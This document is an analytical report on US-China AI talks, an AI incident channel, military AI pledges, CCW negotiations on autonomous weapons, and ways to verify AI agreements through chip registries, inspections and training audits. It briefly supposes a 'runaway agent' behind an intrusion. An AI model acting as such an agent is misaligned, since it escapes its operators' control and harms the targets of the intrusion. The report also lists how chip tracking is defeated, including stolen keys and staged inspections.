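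The next AI exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On November 10, Bessent described the dialogue as under way and the incident channel as still planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Five days later, the caption to a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next session.

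Bessent announced on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI (*China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, full text, Xinhua, 2026).

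### Where the two accounts differ

The September announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the two governments used different names for the technology. Since that month, the official American term for AI has been Super Intelligence, or SI. China's foreign ministry also stressed that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The American text does not make this point.

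| | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", to meet "in November 2026" | The agenda, and whether it includes fielded weapons |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, how fast to report it, who answers |
| Human control | Humans involved in "any military decisions", or in "major military actions" (Bessent, November) | AI "must be kept under human control" (summit statement, September) | Which decisions, and what a human has to do |

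The shift in Bessent's wording changes what the rule would cover. A rule for "any" military decision would apply even to a single drone choosing a single vehicle, while a rule for "major" actions would allow that and forbid only, say, an AI system starting a bombing campaign. "Involved" is also vague. On a loose reading, it includes whoever programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone, even if the machine picked the target, and an officer who approves hundreds of Maven's suggestions a day. Under the looser readings, neither army would have to change anything it does now. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

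The gaps in the incident channel are more practical. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the questions that negotiators put off until November for lack of time: which incidents each side must report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if a state fails to report. The two sides also lacked a common definition of a major risk. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

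Researchers disagree about who should run a US-China dialogue on AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model it on the maritime agreement between the two militaries. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends civilian agencies instead, because political shocks disrupt military contacts most easily. In August 2022, for example, China cancelled the maritime talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The same proposal would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. That is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hours of an incident governments are usually still trying to establish whether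 the act was hostile.

### Pledges among many states

In a voluntary pledge, a government declares publicly how it will develop and use military AI, and other governments can hold it to its word. The United States launched the main one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. States that endorse it pledge to review weapons for compliance with international law, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their service life, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version other states endorsed that November left this out.

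By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Its current standing is doubtful because the United States, its sponsor, has since become less supportive of such texts. A pledge of this kind has no expiry date and requires no formal withdrawal, so it fades if its sponsor loses interest.

Support has fallen over the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more specific blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text, and both the United States and China declined. The text sets out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons,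 clear chains of command, and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves when their adversaries might not.

The pledge has some value because its endorsers include Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. Allies that test their systems to similar standards can fight together more safely, for example. But the pledge does little to reassure the two main rivals about each other, since neither has made it.

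### The case for measures that limit nothing

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreements are not arms control. They restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement. She proposes judging them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

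By that standard, she thinks they are worth pursuing. Both governments see AI as central to their rivalry, but both also worry about its effect on nuclear decisions. As early as 2021, China warned in a position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. A shared worry can support cooperation even where there is little goodwill. Brookings (2026) draws the same conclusion from its long-running unofficial talks with Tsinghua University, which it says have lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

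Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, goes further, arguing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that some restraints serve a state whatever its rival does. His two examples are crisis channels between major powers and a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force. An army whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first, so on this view it needs no proof that its enemy has accepted the same rule. In terms of the games above, restraint is the best choice even if the rival races.

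The argument is strong for crisis channels, which cost little and take away no weapons, and for nuclear launch, where a government has strong reason to fear losing control of its own forces. It is much weaker for lethal force in general. A drone that needs a human's approval can't attack once the enemy jams its radio link, which gives both Russia and Ukraine a reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. Amir himself observes that drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the war in Ukraine faster than any treaty could have regulated them. An army that gains from autonomy will want to know what its enemy is doing before it gives autonomy up.

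### Talk instead of limits

Critics object that dialogue lets governments look responsible while they go on building. Bessent's account partly supports them, because the November understanding he described does not slow the race. He said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead. His government had also tightened China's access to advanced chips that week.

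Talks would displace real limits only if governments gave up a limit that they could otherwise have agreed on. The Cold War record shows instead that talks and limits can go together. The hotline came two months before the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the two governments signed the naval rules at the same Moscow summit as their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. This does not prove that talking leads to limits, since better relations probably helped to produce both.

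The objection has more force against the Political Declaration. Washington launched it while resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and could present the declaration as the better alternative. The US-China talks do not yet serve as an alternative to a limit in this way. Carnegie, which favours talks, rejects both a trade of "chips for safety" and a grand bargain to end the AI competition.

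### If nobody answers, or the answer is false

In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. An unanswered channel can be worse than no channel, because silence can be taken as a sign of hostility. In the calculation above, suppose a restrained B would answer 90% of the time and a hostile B 30% of the time. Silence then cuts A's confidence that B is restrained from 44% to 10%. If a restrained B would answer only half the time, because its officials are slow to reply even when they have nothing to hide, silence cuts that confidence to 36% and an answer raises it only to 56%. A channel therefore becomes more informative as answering becomes routine, so it helps to exchange test messages and hold regular meetings before any crisis. The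 channel also needs staff with the authority to reply without waiting for approval from senior leaders.

Deception is harder to deal with. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. The lie failed because the United States could see the invasion, and Carter publicly dismissed the reply as untrue.

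An explanation about AI would often be harder to check. The evidence may be in a private company's logs, and a state could pass off a deliberate cyberattack as the work of a runaway agent. Honest governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since a full report may reveal how capable a model is or where its defences failed. The receiving state can test a message by asking the sender to shut the agent down and seeing whether the intrusion stops, or by requesting technical details to compare with its own investigators' findings. A sender caught lying will also find it harder to be believed next time. These measures help little if the first false message arrives just before an attack, so a government that uses the channel still needs its own intelligence and defences.

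## Treaty limits on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

A treaty limit on use bans a few military uses of AI and sets conditions on others, whereas hotlines and pledges leave armed forces free to build and use whatever they choose. Such a treaty does not restrict AI research. A laboratory could keep improving image recognition, and an army could keep using it to sort satellite photographs, but the army could not let the same software attack the targets it identified in a crowded city.

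Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework whose five protocols each cover one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

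Most proposals have two tiers. The first bans autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and the second allows the others under conditions. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for rules in August 2026 but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

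From 2024 to 2026, a CCW expert group under a Dutch chair worked on a draft called the rolling text, which the chair revised from session to session. The December 18, 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), starts by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

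The first tier bans attacks on civilians, weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit. It also bars states from making, buying or stockpiling autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except a few for training and countermeasures. Almost all of this is already law for every weapon. The ban on unpredictable effects matters most for AI, because it would rule out a weapon whose commander could not foresee what it would attack.

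The second tier calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The user limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a human, for instance by learning during the operation.
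- The user can switch it off in time "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of these measures requires a human to approve each attack. Commanders would exercise control mostly before launch, by setting the limits within which the machine acts. The measures are worded with "should", so they would be weaker than the bans even if the text became a treaty unchanged. Other provisions cover legal reviews, realistic testing, training and the investigation of incidents.

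By the summer of 2026 the draft no longer restricted targets to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other was a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but an autonomous weapon sent to attack it might strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

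### A ship's gun and a loitering drone

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles arriving too fast for a sailor to aim at. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at them by itself, so it meets the definition. The crew sets the target parameters and the gun shoots at objects rather than people, but under the rolling text neither fact is grounds for exclusion. The gun would arguably count even in manual mode, because the definition depends on what a system "can" do. A further clause allows certain types of system to be excluded later.

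Navies would hardly need that exclusion. The gun fires at a narrow class of targets within a short distance of the ship, and the crew can switch it off, so it would easily meet the second tier's conditions. It can still hit the wrong target, as in 1996, when a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members survived.

The drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, an operator sent it to the area and it selected the propane tank itself. It meets the definition, because an operator who sets parameters has not selected the target. Whether its use would be illegal depends on where and how the operator sends it. An operator can probably anticipate the effects of letting it search for enemy tanks for ten minutes over a stretch of trenches, but can't know who will be standing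 near its target if it circles over a city for an hour.

The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back, but that would not settle the matter either, because the words "and/or" mean a self-destruct timer alone might be enough. The ICRC's second addition would give a clearer answer, since a propane tank is not military by nature.

The definition also excludes two kinds of system that armies use far more than drones that find and choose their own targets. When an operator picks a vehicle and machine vision steers the drone only for the last stretch, a human has selected the target. The same is true when an officer approves a target that Maven has proposed.

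### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that diplomats were unsure whether the United States and Russia would accept any rules. The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16.

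Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On October 23, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

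Russia delayed the conference's opening on Monday in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority still backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028. The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. The drafting took place behind closed doors, so the last column below rests partly on what delegates told him.

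| When | Wording under discussion | What the change removed or weakened | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 | The seven states' one-year deadline | Schialer, as a compromise |
| Thursday evening, November 19 | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol"; new rules only "where necessary" | The certainty that talks would aim at a treaty containing new law | The United States and Russia, which were chipping away at the text |
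| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | The emphasis on new rules, which would follow only "where appropriate" | Unclear; delegates did not know what the term meant |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol", and with it the presumption of a treaty | The majority, to win over Washington and Moscow |
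| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any reference to binding force | The majority, as a further concession |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate, and any indication of the content | Russia |

Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week. Russia reportedly objected to those words, although the convention's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

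The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, Jurist reported. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward in a statement reported in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Older mandates give that view some support. In 2021 the states asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022), and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The 2026 mandate uses "elaborate" again, but the group now has to produce an instrument instead of ideas for one. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute disagreed with the Swiss view, saying in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue". The step forward is small,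 because a single state can still block both the instrument's content and its legal force in 2028.

### How consensus becomes a veto

The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Jurist reported that campaigners counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. A two-thirds rule would have required 86 of the 128 parties, so the 98 could have passed a text if they had all voted for it. Under consensus, they had to keep offering weaker wording until the last objector accepted it.

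An objecting state has little reason to accept the first or second offer. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A diplomat without authority to concede is in a strong position against a majority that wants to avoid ending the talks without an agreement, and the majority ended up making concessions without getting any in return.

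Objectors can also use procedure to slow the talks. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the annual CCW meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, because its president was available only if the meeting was short. The expert group's March 2026 session had more discussion, and Russia spoke more often than any other participant.

A CCW protocol binds only the parties that accept it, so no state needs this veto to avoid new obligations. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Blocking the talks prevents the others from making a rule in a forum that includes all the major military powers. Such a rule would have wide authority and could make Russian weapons look illegitimate even if Russia did not accept it.

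### What governments want

The number of states that support negotiating on the expert group's text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Of those 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW. Most of the increase came in March, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. Automated Decision Research also lists 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general.

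The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Such norms leave American forces free to adopt autonomy as they see fit, and still let the United States promote good practice among allies.

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it also insisted on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The rolling text's bans mostly restate existing law, so the first argument does little to explain why Russia resisted even a text meant to "codify" that law, and the second is a better guide to its conduct.

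China's position is the most ambiguous. In 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on their development. A state under such a ban could build and stockpile the weapons, and its rivals would have to prepare for the possibility that it would use them anyway. China's definition that year was also extremely narrow, covering only weapons that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Neither the Phalanx nor the Zaporizhzhia drone, as investigators describe it, would meet all five conditions. A ban using this definition would constrain China little, since hardly any army would want such a weapon.

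India has called a binding instrument premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW. Its rival Pakistan is one of the most active supporters of a treaty, and told the conference that this decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Israel also opposed a binding treaty in November, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). It has long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Since the 1990s, Israeli industry has sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and strikes enemy radars by itself.

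### UN votes and the rule for nuclear command

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Subject and body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
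| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and China and Israel abstained, Computer Weekly reported. The United States voted for it, but by 2025 had joined Russia in voting against. The 2024 resolution set up a separate UN forum on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On October 29, 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference, 163 states voted for that year's resolution. A yes vote commits a state to little, so many more states vote for these resolutions than are willing to negotiate on the text.

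The nuclear resolution concerned the risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. They could oppose it and still want humans to make launch decisions, because the resolution covers the whole command system, including other software that they may want to use. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle in 2024.

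A rule requiring only that a human make the launch decision would be easy to state but would leave a serious gap. Suppose an AI system warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes, and the president orders a launch. The order would comply with the rule, even though it depended on a machine's reading of radar data. A wider rule could require a second source of warning that does not use the same software, but it would cover systems that nuclear powers keep secret.

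### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had failed to produce bans. Supporters convene their own conference, and no outsider can block the text. The General Assembly can also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, predicted that states would have to choose at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing process. They have extended it for now, but Løvold thinks states that are serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere.

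An outside treaty could have much stronger terms. Its negotiators could restore the rule limiting targets to military objects and ban weapons that target people, without dropping either provision to satisfy Russia. The treaty could also stigmatise such weapons, discourage arms makers in member states from exporting them, and complicate joint operations between members and allies that use them.

Critics reply that the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. The objection also applies to other states, because each would decide whether to join based on what it had to give up. New Zealand and Panama would lose almost nothing. A country that borders Russia would be limiting its own weapons while Russia did not, which is the worst outcome in the games above. Several European states recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, a setback that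 Al-Monitor (2026) mentioned as background to the Geneva talks. Ukraine would have even more reason to stay out.

An outside treaty would therefore do little about competition among the main military powers. It could do more to limit the spread of autonomous weapons to states that do not yet have them, and to police forces and armed groups, a spread the ICRC also fears. Whether the threat of such a treaty could win concessions in the CCW depends on how much the objectors want to avoid one. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine ban, so they may be willing to risk another treaty being made without them.

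### Slower, or only steered

A limit on how autonomous weapons are used mainly changes what armies compete over. If a treaty stopped drones from finding and attacking targets on their own over cities, armies would have more reason to invest in guidance for the last stretch of flight, weapons that attack only tanks and radars, and software that presents targets to a human for quick approval. UN members discussed AI in targeting and decision-making tools in Geneva in June 2026, but the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

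Under the rolling text, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets, and they should test weapons in realistic simulations. This could slow deployment, because an army that sends its drones new recognition software every few weeks would have to wait for lawyers and testers each time. The proposed cap on how many attacks a weapon can make on its own would also slow the fighting, because a human would have to step in before the weapon continued. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* repeatedly raises the fear of a war too fast for humans to control, which the cap would ease. These measures would need to be mandatory, and rivals would need some way to check compliance.

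Steering how states use military AI has value even if it does not slow their competition. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns against judging the talks as "ban or bust", since states may agree on more than they realise. A rule that kept autonomous weapons away from people and towns would save lives even if every army kept buying as many drones as before. In nuclear command, steering would be most of what is needed, because the gravest danger is a mistaken launch, not the amount of AI each side owns.

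## How compliance could be checked

A limit on military AI reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. Inspectors need something they can observe, such as a missile, a chip or a building, and a declared baseline to compare it with. They have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond, and the response has to make cheating not worth the risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause on frontier AI if compute keeps growing.

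### Counting warheads from outside

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 met all these needs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Both missiles came from the same factory and were launched from trucks. The SS-25 was slightly larger, as The Moscow Times (2012) noted, so an American inspector looking at its sealed canister could not tell whether it held an SS-20 instead.

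The two sides agreed to measure the fast neutrons that warheads emit, because three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits, inspectors measured the canisters from outside and compared the readings with the benchmarks. If they differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened regardless of the readings. In the first three years each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. The host had to get the team to the site within nine hours, which left little time to drive a missile away.

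The detector showed how many warheads a missile carried and very little else, so the Soviet Union could allow the measurement without revealing how its permitted missiles worked. American inspectors later used newer neutron detectors in Russia under the New START treaty to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

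### The transparency-security trade-off

The United States had first proposed much broader "anytime, anywhere" INF inspections of any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because inspectors could have studied the missiles it was allowed to keep. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have brought Soviet inspectors close to stealth technology and other secrets.

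Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring likely enough to detect cheating can also give the monitoring state too large an advantage in a war or an arms race. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If the least intrusive inspection that would reassure one side would endanger the other, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off not arming.

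A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose state B could run a secret weapons programme for a year at a cost of 1, with a 10% chance of a success worth 50. Cheating then has an expected gain of 4. If state A finds out, B loses a reward for compliance worth 10, so A's chance of finding out must be at least 40% to deter cheating. A successful programme reveals itself, which provides 10 of those 40 percentage points. To provide the other 30, A must detect an unfinished programme one time in three.

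Suppose A's spies alone would detect a violation by B 20% of the time, which is too low for A, so A needs inspections. At that level of detection, the agreement is worth 6 units more to A than attacking B, but inspections also reveal information about B's defences that makes an attack more attractive. If each extra ten percentage points of detection makes an attack worth 3 units more, inspections can raise detection to 40% before A would rather attack, and a deal is possible. If each ten points makes an attack worth 6 units more, inspections have to stop at 30%, which is still too low for A, so no level of access satisfies both states.

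Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, although it no longer had the weapons programmes the inspectors were looking for. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the office that had hidden the programmes also guarded his life. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built. They did not limit air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes, and Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed how small its military stocks were.

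Other scholars attribute the rarity of arms control to domestic politics or to each superpower's hope of staying ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object to agreements largely because they consider the inspections both sides can tolerate too weak. The cases fit this account well, but they do not show how many agreements states would have reached if inspections had been harmless.

Better satellites ease the trade-off by making some inspections unnecessary. A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to believe that it contained no spies, and they have reason to doubt this because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

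A military data centre is a moderately hard case. A rival that counts its chips learns how much computing power the armed forces have and, from the address, where to aim a missile. Examining what the chips are running could expose war plans, intelligence sources and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the rival could copy. A chip count is therefore closer to the neutron reading, while full access to the machines is closer to "anytime anywhere". The same building may also serve hospitals and banks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian value.

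A drone's targeting software is hard to open to inspection because the code inspectors need to check is the same code the state needs to keep secret. Anyone able to run it could find out which vehicles it recognises and which camouflage fools it, and could have tanks repainted to evade it within days. Inspectors cannot easily avoid this problem by looking only at a harmless part of the software.

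### Tools for large-scale AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale AI into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close the technical tools are to use. The table combines these two assessments with more recent developments.

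| Tool | What it detects | What defeats it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips that disappear or leave their declared site | Smuggling; untraced older chips; theft of a chip's secret key | No international registry; location software runs on some chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Dummy equipment; sites nobody has declared | Yes |
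| Satellite and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Small, dispersed or disguised sites | Yes, for large sites |
| Mechanisms on the chip | How much computing a chip does, and possibly what kind | Tampering; flaws hidden by the manufacturer | Some security features do; a treaty-grade meter does not |
| Audits of training records | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Records designed to pass a partial check; work on hidden chips | Only as research |
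| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that insiders know about | Loyal or frightened staff; very small teams | Yes, with uncertain effectiveness |

**Registries.** A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from the factory to disposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread training across many small sites, but the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. For example, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

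Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which was able to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. But a smuggler who extracts the chip's secret key can have another device answer in its place. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to use its location software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud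 Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. These measures are meant to keep American chips out of China. Under a treaty, China would also want to know where American chips were, and it would be unlikely to accept an American company's word.

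Inspectors can visit a data centre and read serial numbers without any new technology, but a determined host can stage what they see. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works, and suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips.

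Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too.

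**Mechanisms on the chip.** Designers have proposed circuits that would count a chip's operations and shut it down when it used up its allowance. One design would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the circuits. Buyers would also have to trust the manufacturer not to build in a secret way around them.

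Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both sides could examine and fit to existing machines, such as taps on the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster.

**Training records.** A developer could save regular snapshots of the model during training. A verifier would re-run a few stretches of the training and check that they produced the same results. The verifier would also add up the computing time the declared work required, to see whether the site's chips had enough time left for a secret run. Re-running the training requires a computer cluster that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

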